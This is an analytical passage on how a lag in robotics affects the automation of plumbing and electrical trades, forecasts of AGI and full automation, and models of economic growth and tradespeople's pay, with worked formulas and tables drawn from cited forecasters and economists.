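Engineers have often automated handwork with machines that work differently from a person. A dishwasher, for example, sprays plates with hot water instead of scrubbing them. Builders can also reduce the skilled work a house requires by changing what they build it from. When plasterboard replaced traditional plaster in most American homes in the mid-twentieth century, builders no longer needed a machine that could spread wet plaster over thin strips of wood.

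Plumbing has changed in the same way. To solder a copper joint, a plumber cuts and cleans the pipe, brushes on flux, heats the joint with a torch and feeds in the solder. With a push-fit fitting, the plumber cuts the pipe squarely and pushes it in until a rubber seal and a ring of metal teeth hold it. Flexible plastic pipe also bends round corners, so it needs fewer joints. If a house needs 60 soldered joints at ten minutes each, they take ten hours. If flexible pipe reduces that to 25 push-fit joints at two minutes each, they take 50 minutes, which saves more than 90% of the time without a robot. The work also becomes simple enough for some homeowners to do themselves.

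Prefabrication also cuts the work on site. A factory can assemble a whole bathroom or a rack of pipes, which a crew only has to connect. Contractors haven't made much use of robots for this. Building Design+Construction reported an earlier BuiltWorlds survey in which only 6% used robots for prefabrication, while 35% used autonomous heavy equipment. But prefabrication can save labour even if people do all the assembly, because factory workers don't have to travel or work around other trades.

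Forecasts based on robot skill miss this route because they cover only whether a machine can do the tasks plumbers do today. Frey and Osborne did consider prefabrication when they rated construction jobs, which was one of the better ideas in their study. To predict adoption, a forecaster should also ask how many hours of skilled work each new house or repair needs and how fast that number is falling.

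Redesign has limits, though. The United States adds only about one new home a year for every hundred existing ones, so a change that works only in new houses takes decades to reach most homes. Push-fit parts also work in old houses, but someone still has to find the leak and get at the pipe. Plumbers may spend less time on each joint, but the country has at least as many of them now as when push-fit fittings became common there in the 2000s.

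### Jobs and pay

The United States had about 820,000 electricians and 500,000 plumbers and pipefitters in 2024, including the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Median pay was about $62,000 a year for electricians and $63,000 for plumbers, around a quarter more than the median for all workers. The Bureau expected jobs to grow 9% for electricians and 4% for plumbers by 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The outcome of these forecasts is not yet known. They assume gradual change, so they would not account for a sudden breakthrough in robotics.

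Small contractors still struggle to find workers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also cites a survey in which about 38% of contractors said AI was having a measurable effect on their business. Software can help with quotes and schedules without doing the physical work. In *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, Loria (2026) reports that a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group found that AI had not led to significant job cuts in construction.

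AI is also creating work for the trades. American spending on building data centres roughly tripled between late 2022 and the middle of 2025, to about $40 billion a year. Electricians install the power supply and backup systems in these buildings, and pipefitters install much of the cooling. Hinton's advice to learn a trade has worked out well so far, partly because of this construction for AI companies.

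That demand may not last a whole career. Building a data centre takes far more electricians than running one. The number of electricians employed in the United States fell by about a sixth between 2007 and 2010, when construction collapsed, and no robot has ever affected the trade that much. Data centres also consist of long rows of nearly identical equipment, so contractors can build whole electrical rooms and cooling units in factories and deliver them to the site. An apprentice who wants work that is hard to automate would do better to learn to find faults in old houses.

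## What a delay in robotics means for AI timelines

Slow progress in robotics doesn't necessarily delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people across a very wide range of tasks. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was two to three years away, having estimated three to five years earlier in 2026. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His forecast could come true even if no robot can change a tap, so it would be a mistake to add ten years to it because robotics is behind.

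### AGI with and without hands

Most current definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work. The DeepMind Institute defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult".

Even definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks can lead to dates years apart. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses "minimal AGI" for AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

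A few definitions of general AI require a body. The AI researcher Gary Marcus's definition requires a robot for some tasks, according to a comparison in The Decoder. The Metaculus question about general AI includes a robot test, in which the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions. The system must also pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.

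*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the site's median date for this question was July 2033, compared with February 2028 for a question about "weakly general AI". The community therefore expected the harder standard to be met more than five years later. The robotics requirement may account for only part of that gap, because the conversation test is also hard. Assembling the model car is also easier than plumbing, since the parts are new and easy to reach and the instructions are complete.

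Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that forecasters who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median timeline just by changing the definition. Cotra's own forecasts also vary by definition. Cotra thinks AI might matter more than people to progress in AI research in about four years. A much more demanding standard is "self-sufficient" AI, a population of AI systems that could keep itself running and growing if every human died, with robots to do the mining, repairs and chip-making. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, called this plausible within five to ten years.

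In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra predicts that AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. But according to Cotra, Lee had written that the necessary cognitive abilities might exist within ten years, so much of their disagreement is about how long robotics will lag behind those abilities.

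### Three milestones

Forecasts of "powerful AI" usually refer to one of three milestones, and a lag in robotics affects them very differently.

| Milestone | Example forecast | Direct delay from slow robots | Physical work that still matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Daniel Kokotajlo: even chance by the end of 2028 | None | Chip plants, power supply |
| AI can do all remote work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts: median of 2050 | None | The same, plus laboratory experiments |
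| Machines can do all work | Cotra: probably by about 2036; Lee: median of about 2076 | The whole lag | All of it |

These forecasters disagree more about AI in general than about robots. Cotra's date for machines that can manage without people is 14 years earlier than the panel's median date for AI that can do desk jobs. We therefore can't estimate how far robotics will lag by subtracting one forecaster's date from another's.

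The first milestone is the automation of AI research. Cotra would consider it reached if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a date for this milestone in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%. Neither forecast depends on progress in robotics, because AI researchers do nearly all their experiments on computers.

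Those computers still have to be built. In April 2026, Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* allows that AI improving itself could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute". But people already build chip plants and power stations, so a lack of robots slows the growth in computing power without stopping it. Suppose automated research needs eight times as much computing power as a company has. If human builders can double the supply every year, the company waits three years. If robots could halve the doubling time, it would wait half as long, so the lack of robots adds 18 months.

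Robots might speed up chip-making less than that, because it may be limited at least as much by knowledge as by physical labor. Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work, and that what they lack is specialists who know which settings keep a particular machine running. Lee says that if everyone in the industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, because chipmakers can't keep up with demand.

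*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a good test for the second milestone, in which a computer must learn and do a job as well as a skilled remote worker could. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter standard. AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could meet this standard in chemistry without handling any equipment, so someone would still have to run the experiments.

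That could hold back the science even after AI reaches the milestone. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis leads, says its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drugs bind to proteins in the hardest cases. But 澎湃新闻 reported that the company was still preparing for its first human trial five years after DeepMind spun it off. Better predictions can improve the choice of drug, but they don't shorten the time patients take to respond to it.

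### Why the lag might shrink

The case for a short lag is that AI would stop being a bystander once it could do all the thinking. It could design robots, write their control software and tell people how to build them. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, develop this argument for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect physical work to be automated after cognitive work, partly because data about it is expensive to collect. They then describe three stages:

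1. AI directs human workers.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots.
3. Very small machines build things atom by atom.

The first stage doesn't require better robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that former office workers taking up manual jobs could double it again. The product is 12, which they round to about ten. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the best workers might be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, since AI instructions don't give a former accountant a plumber's manual skill.

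AI-directed workers could shorten the lag by building robot factories faster and recording their own work as training data. But their work wouldn't itself count toward the third milestone, because people would still be doing the handwork. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society by directing people through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them.

In the second stage, growth could speed up dramatically. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots able to build more robots would at first double in about a year. They also expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings, as robots become easier to make. If the first doubling takes *D* years and the rate doubles after every *k* doublings, the total time approaches

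*kD*(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*kD*.

With *D* = 1 and *k* = 3, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so something must slow the growth before then. The early part of the calculation is more informative. Nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase, would take 54 years at the recent pace but five and a quarter years on these assumptions. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

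This feedback loop starts only when robots can do nearly all the work at a factory and its suppliers, so it can't explain how the first capable robot arrives. It would shorten the time between the capability date and the adoption date. To shorten the embodiment lag itself, AI has to speed up robotics research.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts with software for this reason. Its first milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecast then estimates how quickly AI would improve after that if computing power for training did not increase. In the scenario, capable robots come later, when AI far beyond human ability can help design and manufacture them.

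How much this would help depends on how much of robotics research is thinking. If a share *a* of the work is thinking and programming, and AI does that share *s* times faster, a lag of *L* years becomes

*L*(1 − *a* + *a*/*s*).

Suppose the lag would otherwise be ten years, with 60% of it spent on thinking. If AI does that thinking ten times faster, the lag shrinks to 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast AI would reduce it only to four, unless the company could also build and test more robots in parallel. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who agree about superhuman AI can still disagree by years about robots.

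Cotra thinks better software matters more for robots than better hardware, as it did for self-driving cars. Progress in 2026 gives this some support, since robots with simple grippers learned to pack phones and open jars when their models improved. Lee emphasises hands, battery life and repairs, and Tesla's trouble with breaking hands supports that view. Folding laundry mostly requires better software, but a robot that loosens corroded nuts all year will also need better hardware.

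### Factories, gears and waiting

Even a perfect robot design would take time to reach customers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots suddenly become useful for most manual tasks at the end of 2027 and that funding is unlimited. They assume ordinary human managers and engineers, so superhuman AI could make production grow faster than they estimate.

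A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant to build robots could take six to ten months. The parts that limit production most are reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. Current output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went to them. Robots with highly dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, which would cut that to roughly 170,000. The shortage would probably limit plumbing robots more than warehouse robots, which can work with simpler hands.

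Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Wartime production gives some support for such growth. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War raised demand, and 2.8-fold a year once it had. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government spending.

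Ten million robots a year is still small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If manufacturers made 10 million in 2031 and doubled output every year, the total would pass a billion in 2037, assuming none wore out. That is ten years after the imagined breakthrough, which matches the fast end of Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

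Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would stop the expansion, because past economies have substituted other materials, used less or mined more. They add that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of common elements. This is a good argument against a permanent limit but a weak one against delays, because an abundance of common elements won't help a factory that runs short of reducers in 2029.

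Testing also takes time that faster thinking can't remove. A plumbing robot's joints have to hold for years, and while engineers can speed up some tests with heat and pressure, a few faults will appear only in real houses. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Lee also cites Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere during a visit six years before the conversation with Cotra. The company grew a lot, but its robots are still absent from most pavements, perhaps because of repair costs and thin profits.

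Regulators could delay adoption by years in some countries. Safety rules might keep robots out of homes after factories have adopted them, as California's ban kept Waymo off freeways while its cars continued on city streets. A government that cared less about safety could move faster, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage. The fastest country matters most for a global capability date, but local licensing rules matter more for a plumber in Ohio.

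### Adding a lag to a forecast

A forecaster who wants a date for the third milestone can start with a forecast for desk work and add a lag. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast is convenient for this because its definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

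To get a complete curve, assume that the probability is zero at the start of 2027, rises in straight lines between those dates, and reaches 100% in 2100. Then assume three possible lags:

- 3 years, with a weight of 30%, if AI solves most of robotics quickly
- 10 years, with a weight of 40%, close to the 11 years between Google's first road tests and public driverless rides
- 25 years, with a weight of 30%, if hands and reliability remain stubborn problems.

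The weights are a judgment, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor in the 2023 survey is not a good alternative, because question wording probably explains much of it.

If *F*(*t*) is the probability that AI can do desk work by year *t*, the probability that robots can match people at physical work too is

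*G*(*t*) = 0.3*F*(*t* − 3) + 0.4*F*(*t* − 10) + 0.3*F*(*t* − 25).

The median moves from 2050 to 2064. The chance by 2040 falls from 27% to 9%, still assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. (Multiplying by 0.8 removes that assumption.)

Past errors suggest that the range of lags should be wider. In 1964 the RAND panel expected to wait at most 26 years for robot servants, but the wait has now lasted 62. Between 1988 and 1999, Moravec moved his date for AGI from 2010 to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). So the long lag could easily double to 50 years. Forecasters have also expected progress to be much slower than it was. In 2016 AI researchers expected to wait 43 years for AI that routinely proves theorems, and it took about ten. Cutting the short lag to a year allows for a similar surprise in robotics.

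The starting forecast may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years gives two to nine years. The second row of the table therefore uses an invented early forecast, with a median of 2031 and a tail to 2060. Each cell gives the dates by which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

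| Starting forecast | Desk work | With lags of 3, 10 and 25 years | With lags of 1, 10 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2039, 2050, 2065 | 2051, 2064, 2081 | 2050, 2070, 2094 |
| Early forecast | 2029, 2031, 2036 | 2038, 2044, 2056 | 2037, 2044, 2078 |

Widening the lag barely changes the early dates, but it pushes the late ones back by 13 years for the expert panel and 22 for the early forecast. The lag also makes up a larger share of the wait for people who expect AGI soon: 13 of the 17 years until the early forecast's new median, compared with 14 of 37 for the expert panel's. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 therefore has to think hard about robots before predicting when machines could do everything. Thinking about AI itself is more informative for someone who expects AGI in 2050.

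The calculation treats the lag as independent of the date when AI masters desk work, which is probably wrong. If that date is 2060, robotics companies will have had 34 more years to improve their machines, and the lag could be close to zero or negative. If it is 2029, they will have had little time, although AI could start helping them sooner. The extra time for robotics would make the latest dates in the table earlier, especially for the expert panel.

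All these dates are estimates of when robots could do the work. The early forecast gives a 50% chance that robots could match people at physical work by 2044, when an 18-year-old who began a plumbing apprenticeship in 2026 would be 36. Licensing rules, limited robot production and high costs could keep that plumber employed for many years afterwards.

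## What a delay in robotics means for growth and wages

Suppose AI can do all desk work by 2031, but robots can't match people at physical work until 2044. Between those years, companies would have almost unlimited design, analysis and paperwork, but only as much plumbing, building and nursing as people could do. Economic growth and tradespeople's pay would both depend largely on how far extra desk work could make up for a shortage of physical work.

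### Why slow work can hold back growth

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with slow-growing productivity often take up a growing share of the economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year on software and $1,000 on home repairs. If software becomes a hundred times cheaper, the household can buy the same programs for $10. Repairs then make up 99% of the combined bill, and making software free would save only another $10.

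An industry's share of the economy can shrink as its products become cheaper to make. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Cheaper production doesn't always have this effect, though. Epoch AI gives the example of British textiles, which became a larger part of the economy after power looms and spinning machines made cloth much cheaper to produce.

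*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies Baumol's idea to AI. In its model, the economy needs many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. In one case, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so people eventually do almost none of them. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do, which the paper calls "weak links", are essential and expensive.

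Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti then estimated how much weak links had mattered in the past. They found that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving steadily. That figure is shaky because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the estimated advantage of machines over people almost vanished. They also assumed that businesses first automate the tasks at which people are least productive, and justified this with Moravec's paradox, which nobody has properly tested.

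*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit total output. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. On their assumptions, if 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited automation of the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6 times. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks.

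### Unlimited desk work, limited handwork

A simple version of the model divides all work into cognitive work, *C*, and physical work, *P*. Output is

*Y* = [*aC*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*P*<sup>*r*</sup>]<sup>1/*r*</sup>, with *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*.

Here *a* is the weight of cognitive work, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. If *s* is close to zero, the economy needs the two kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If *s* is very large, either can replace the other almost freely. (When *s* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *C*<sup>*a*</sup>*P*<sup>1−*a*</sup>.)

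Let *a* be 0.5, and let *C* and *P* both start at 1, so that output starts at 1 too. Now let AI increase *C* without limit while *P* stays the same. If *s* is below 1, *r* is negative, so *C*<sup>*r*</sup> shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of

(1 − *a*)<sup>1/*r*</sup>*P* = 2<sup>*s*/(1−*s*)</sup>*P*.

| Elasticity, *s* | Output when *C* = 10 | Output when *C* = 100 | Ceiling | Ceiling if *P* doubles |
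|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None | None |

When *s* is 0.5 or less, most of the gain in output comes by the time cognitive work has grown tenfold, and better AI adds very little after that. When *s* is 0.8, the ceiling on output is high, but even a hundredfold increase in cognitive work takes output only a third of the way to it.

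The last column shows what happens if displaced office workers take up physical work. Each ceiling is a multiple of *P*, so doubling *P* doubles the ceiling. Doubling *P* is optimistic, because it would require as many newcomers as there are physical workers today, all as skilled as the current workers.

The result also depends on how work is divided between *C* and *P*. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses a more detailed version of the formula and counts surgery and classroom teaching as physical, because someone has to be there. Counting more work as physical lowers the estimate of what AI can achieve without robots.

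### Why estimates range from 1% to more than tenfold

Epoch AI used the same formula to estimate what would happen if AI automated all remote work, meaning anything a person can do from home with a computer. It had the language model GPT-4o classify the tasks in American occupations, and GPT-4o labeled 34% of them as remote. People could do all five of the most important tasks from home in only 13% of occupations.

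Epoch AI then assumed that AI would increase the supply of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that about half of the displaced people would move into other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, which it considered pessimistic, output would roughly double. With an elasticity of 10, output would grow more than tenfold. If this took a decade, the economy would grow by more than 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second.

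A good part of the pessimistic estimate comes from displaced workers who move into non-remote jobs. With a remote share of 34%, the formula gives a ceiling of about 1.5 if nobody changes jobs. If half of the displaced workers move, non-remote work grows by about a quarter and the ceiling rises to 1.9.

Epoch AI preferred the higher elasticity, partly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work altogether. But this is weak evidence that desk work can replace physical work such as plumbing. An accountant working from home was still doing accounting, so the episode mostly shows that people can do desk work in different places. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar objection, that a large share of tasks may have been suitable for remote work all along,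 but argues that automating those tasks would then have a large effect anyway.

Its second piece of evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. Most fell between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested a value closer to 4. But both groups do some desk work and some handwork, so this isn't quite the right comparison either.

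Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, based on research into how easily machines can replace workers. They calculate that unlimited automation of cognitive work that makes up a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 50%, and with 0.75, output would more than triple. Both analyses automate about a third of the economy, so the elasticity accounts for most of the difference between their results. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to weak links.

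The elasticity probably depends on how long people have to adjust. No amount of free legal advice or software will fix a leaking pipe this month, but over twenty years better design could reduce the number of leaks, and video calls could replace some of the travel that keeps mechanics busy. A value below 1 therefore seems more plausible for the first few years after AI can do desk work well than for later decades.

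Forecasts for the next decade are often low for a different reason, mainly that they assume AI will affect a limited share of tasks and save a limited amount on each. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.7 points. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) puts the gain at up to 0.9 points. Over ten years, these rates add up to about 1%, 7% and 9%. The paper also finds that Baumol's effect matters little if buyers can switch easily between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely to where they are needed.

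*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the extent of automation matters. Its three scenarios, which the Anthropic Institute published without probabilities, all use an elasticity of 0.5. AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The gain on each task also differs between scenarios.

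| Estimate | What AI automates | Elasticity | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, optimistic | All remote work | 10 | More than tenfold |
| Epoch AI, pessimistic | All remote work | 0.5 | About 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti | Cognitive work worth a third of GDP | 0.3 | Under 20% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% of tasks by 2030 | 0.5 | 32.4% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% of tasks by 2030 | 0.5 | 8.3% by 2030 |
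| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% of tasks by 2030 | 0.5 | 1.6% by 2030 |

Growth forecasts to 2030 therefore depend most on how much desk work AI will take over, while estimates of what AI could do for the economy without robots depend more on the elasticity.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate machines gradually taking over more of both production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the simulated result depends heavily on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks.

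### What happens to tradespeople's pay

In a competitive market, an hour of physical work earns what it adds to output. In the simple formula, that is

(1 − *a*)(*Y*/*P*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>.

Pay for physical work therefore rises when output grows faster than the supply of that work. The table shows this pay relative to its starting level, again with *a* at 0.5 and with *s* at 0.5.

| Cognitive work, *C* | Pay if nobody changes jobs | Pay if newcomers double *P* |
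|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Newcomers lower pay for physical work the most when AI replaces office workers without greatly increasing the amount of cognitive work done. In the first row, pay falls by more than half because twice as many people do physical work while the amount of cognitive work stays the same. If cognitive work has grown tenfold, the same influx lowers pay by only about a sixth. A plumber's pay would therefore fall less if AI were far better than office workers than if it were just good enough to replace them.

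Kording and Marinescu find a similar pattern for wages in general. In their main simulation, wages rise as AI takes over the first cognitive tasks and fall later, as workers crowd into physical jobs. Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. But if the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages in the simulation rise for as long as cognitive work is being automated and then level off. Investment in physical equipment would also support wages, since workers who move into physical jobs add more to output when they have good tools.

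Korinek and colleagues estimate the effect on two broad groups of workers. Compared with a future without AI, pay in 2030 changes as follows.

| Scenario | Cognitive occupations | All other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| Substantial | −0.3% | +5.9% |
| Extreme | −11.5% | +33.6% |

The second group includes electricians and construction workers, but also cleaners, cooks and carers. Its pay rises so much in the extreme scenario partly because few cognitive workers move into it. In normal times, about 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find work do so in the second group. The extreme scenario makes that move much harder, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. In the model, both groups earn the same wage once everyone has had time to adjust, so the 33.6% gain is not a permanent reward for learning a trade.

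Licensed trades might keep more of that gain than other manual jobs. A displaced office worker can start cleaning or delivering parcels within weeks, but in many states can't legally rewire a house without years of training. But households that have just lost an office salary may put off replacing a bathroom, and Korinek and colleagues leave out that kind of fall in spending.

Pay data show no scarcity premium for the trades up to 2024. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay rose by about 11% for American electricians and 14% for plumbers between May 2019 and May 2024, compared with 24% for all workers. Consumer prices rose by about 23%, so the typical electrician and plumber could buy less than before. These figures don't refute the model, because for most of that period AI could not yet do much office work, and low-paid workers got unusually large raises after the pandemic.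 In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues still described AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted. They point out that this is consistent both with modest effects in the future and with the very beginning of extreme ones.

Robots would eventually end the scarcity of physical work. Suppose cognitive work has grown tenfold and nobody has changed jobs, so physical work pays 3.3 times its starting level. If robots then raise the total amount of physical work tenfold, output also reaches ten times its starting level, but hourly pay for human physical work falls back to where it started. If they raise it twentyfold, pay falls to less than half its starting level.

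*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out where wages settle once machines can do every kind of work, including physical work. People can still earn money, because a machine that does their job uses computing power and energy that could do something else. But their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power and other machine resources needed to do the same work. If a robot can do an hour of a plumber's work for $37, a firm has little reason to pay a plumber $45.

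Workers with a skill that machines lack can earn a large premium. Restrepo describes two ways this premium can end. If computing power is plentiful but a better algorithm is needed, wages drop suddenly when someone finds it. If the algorithm exists but computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages adjust smoothly. The trades look more like the second case, because factories would need years to build enough robots even after the first good one appeared. A plumber's pay would probably stop rising and then slip, leaving some time to retire or retrain.

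Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages would be at least as high as they were before general AI. Workers could always set up an area without AI and produce what they used to, so their total wages in a competitive market can't fall below that level. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, workers would have to outbid AI companies for it. Even if total wages don't fall, wages in a particular trade could. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero in any case, because machines produce nearly all of the additional output.

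### A lag of five years or twenty

The same formula shows how much the embodiment lag matters to a growth forecast. Suppose AI masters desk work in year 0 and raises cognitive work a hundredfold over the next ten years. Cognitive work then stays at that level. Physical work doesn't grow until robots match people, then grows by 10% a year, about as fast as China's economy grew during its long boom. The table shows output after 20 years as a multiple of its starting level, with average yearly growth in brackets. It leaves out growth from all other sources.

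| Elasticity, *s* | Five-year lag | Twenty-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 (8.3%) | 1.2 (0.9%) |
| 0.5 | 8.0 (11.0%) | 2.0 (3.5%) |
| 0.8 | 15.0 (14.5%) | 5.3 (8.7%) |
| 2 | 36.3 (19.7%) | 30.3 (18.6%) |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the longer lag leaves the economy a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. If the elasticity is 2, output is only about a sixth lower, because people can mostly use cheap cognitive work instead. Forecasters therefore need a view about robots if they believe in weak links, but can nearly ignore robots if they think desk work can replace most handwork.

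The two lags give identical forecasts for the first five years, so it is reasonable for Korinek and colleagues to leave advances in robotics out of a model that stops in 2030. They give robotics as the main reason for stopping there.

The twenty-year column is probably too pessimistic, because it holds the amount of physical work fixed until robots arrive. Office workers would have two decades to retrain. If they doubled the amount of physical work in that time, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would reach 3.9 times its starting level instead of 2.0. AI advice could also make existing tradespeople more productive, as Davidson and Hadshar expect.
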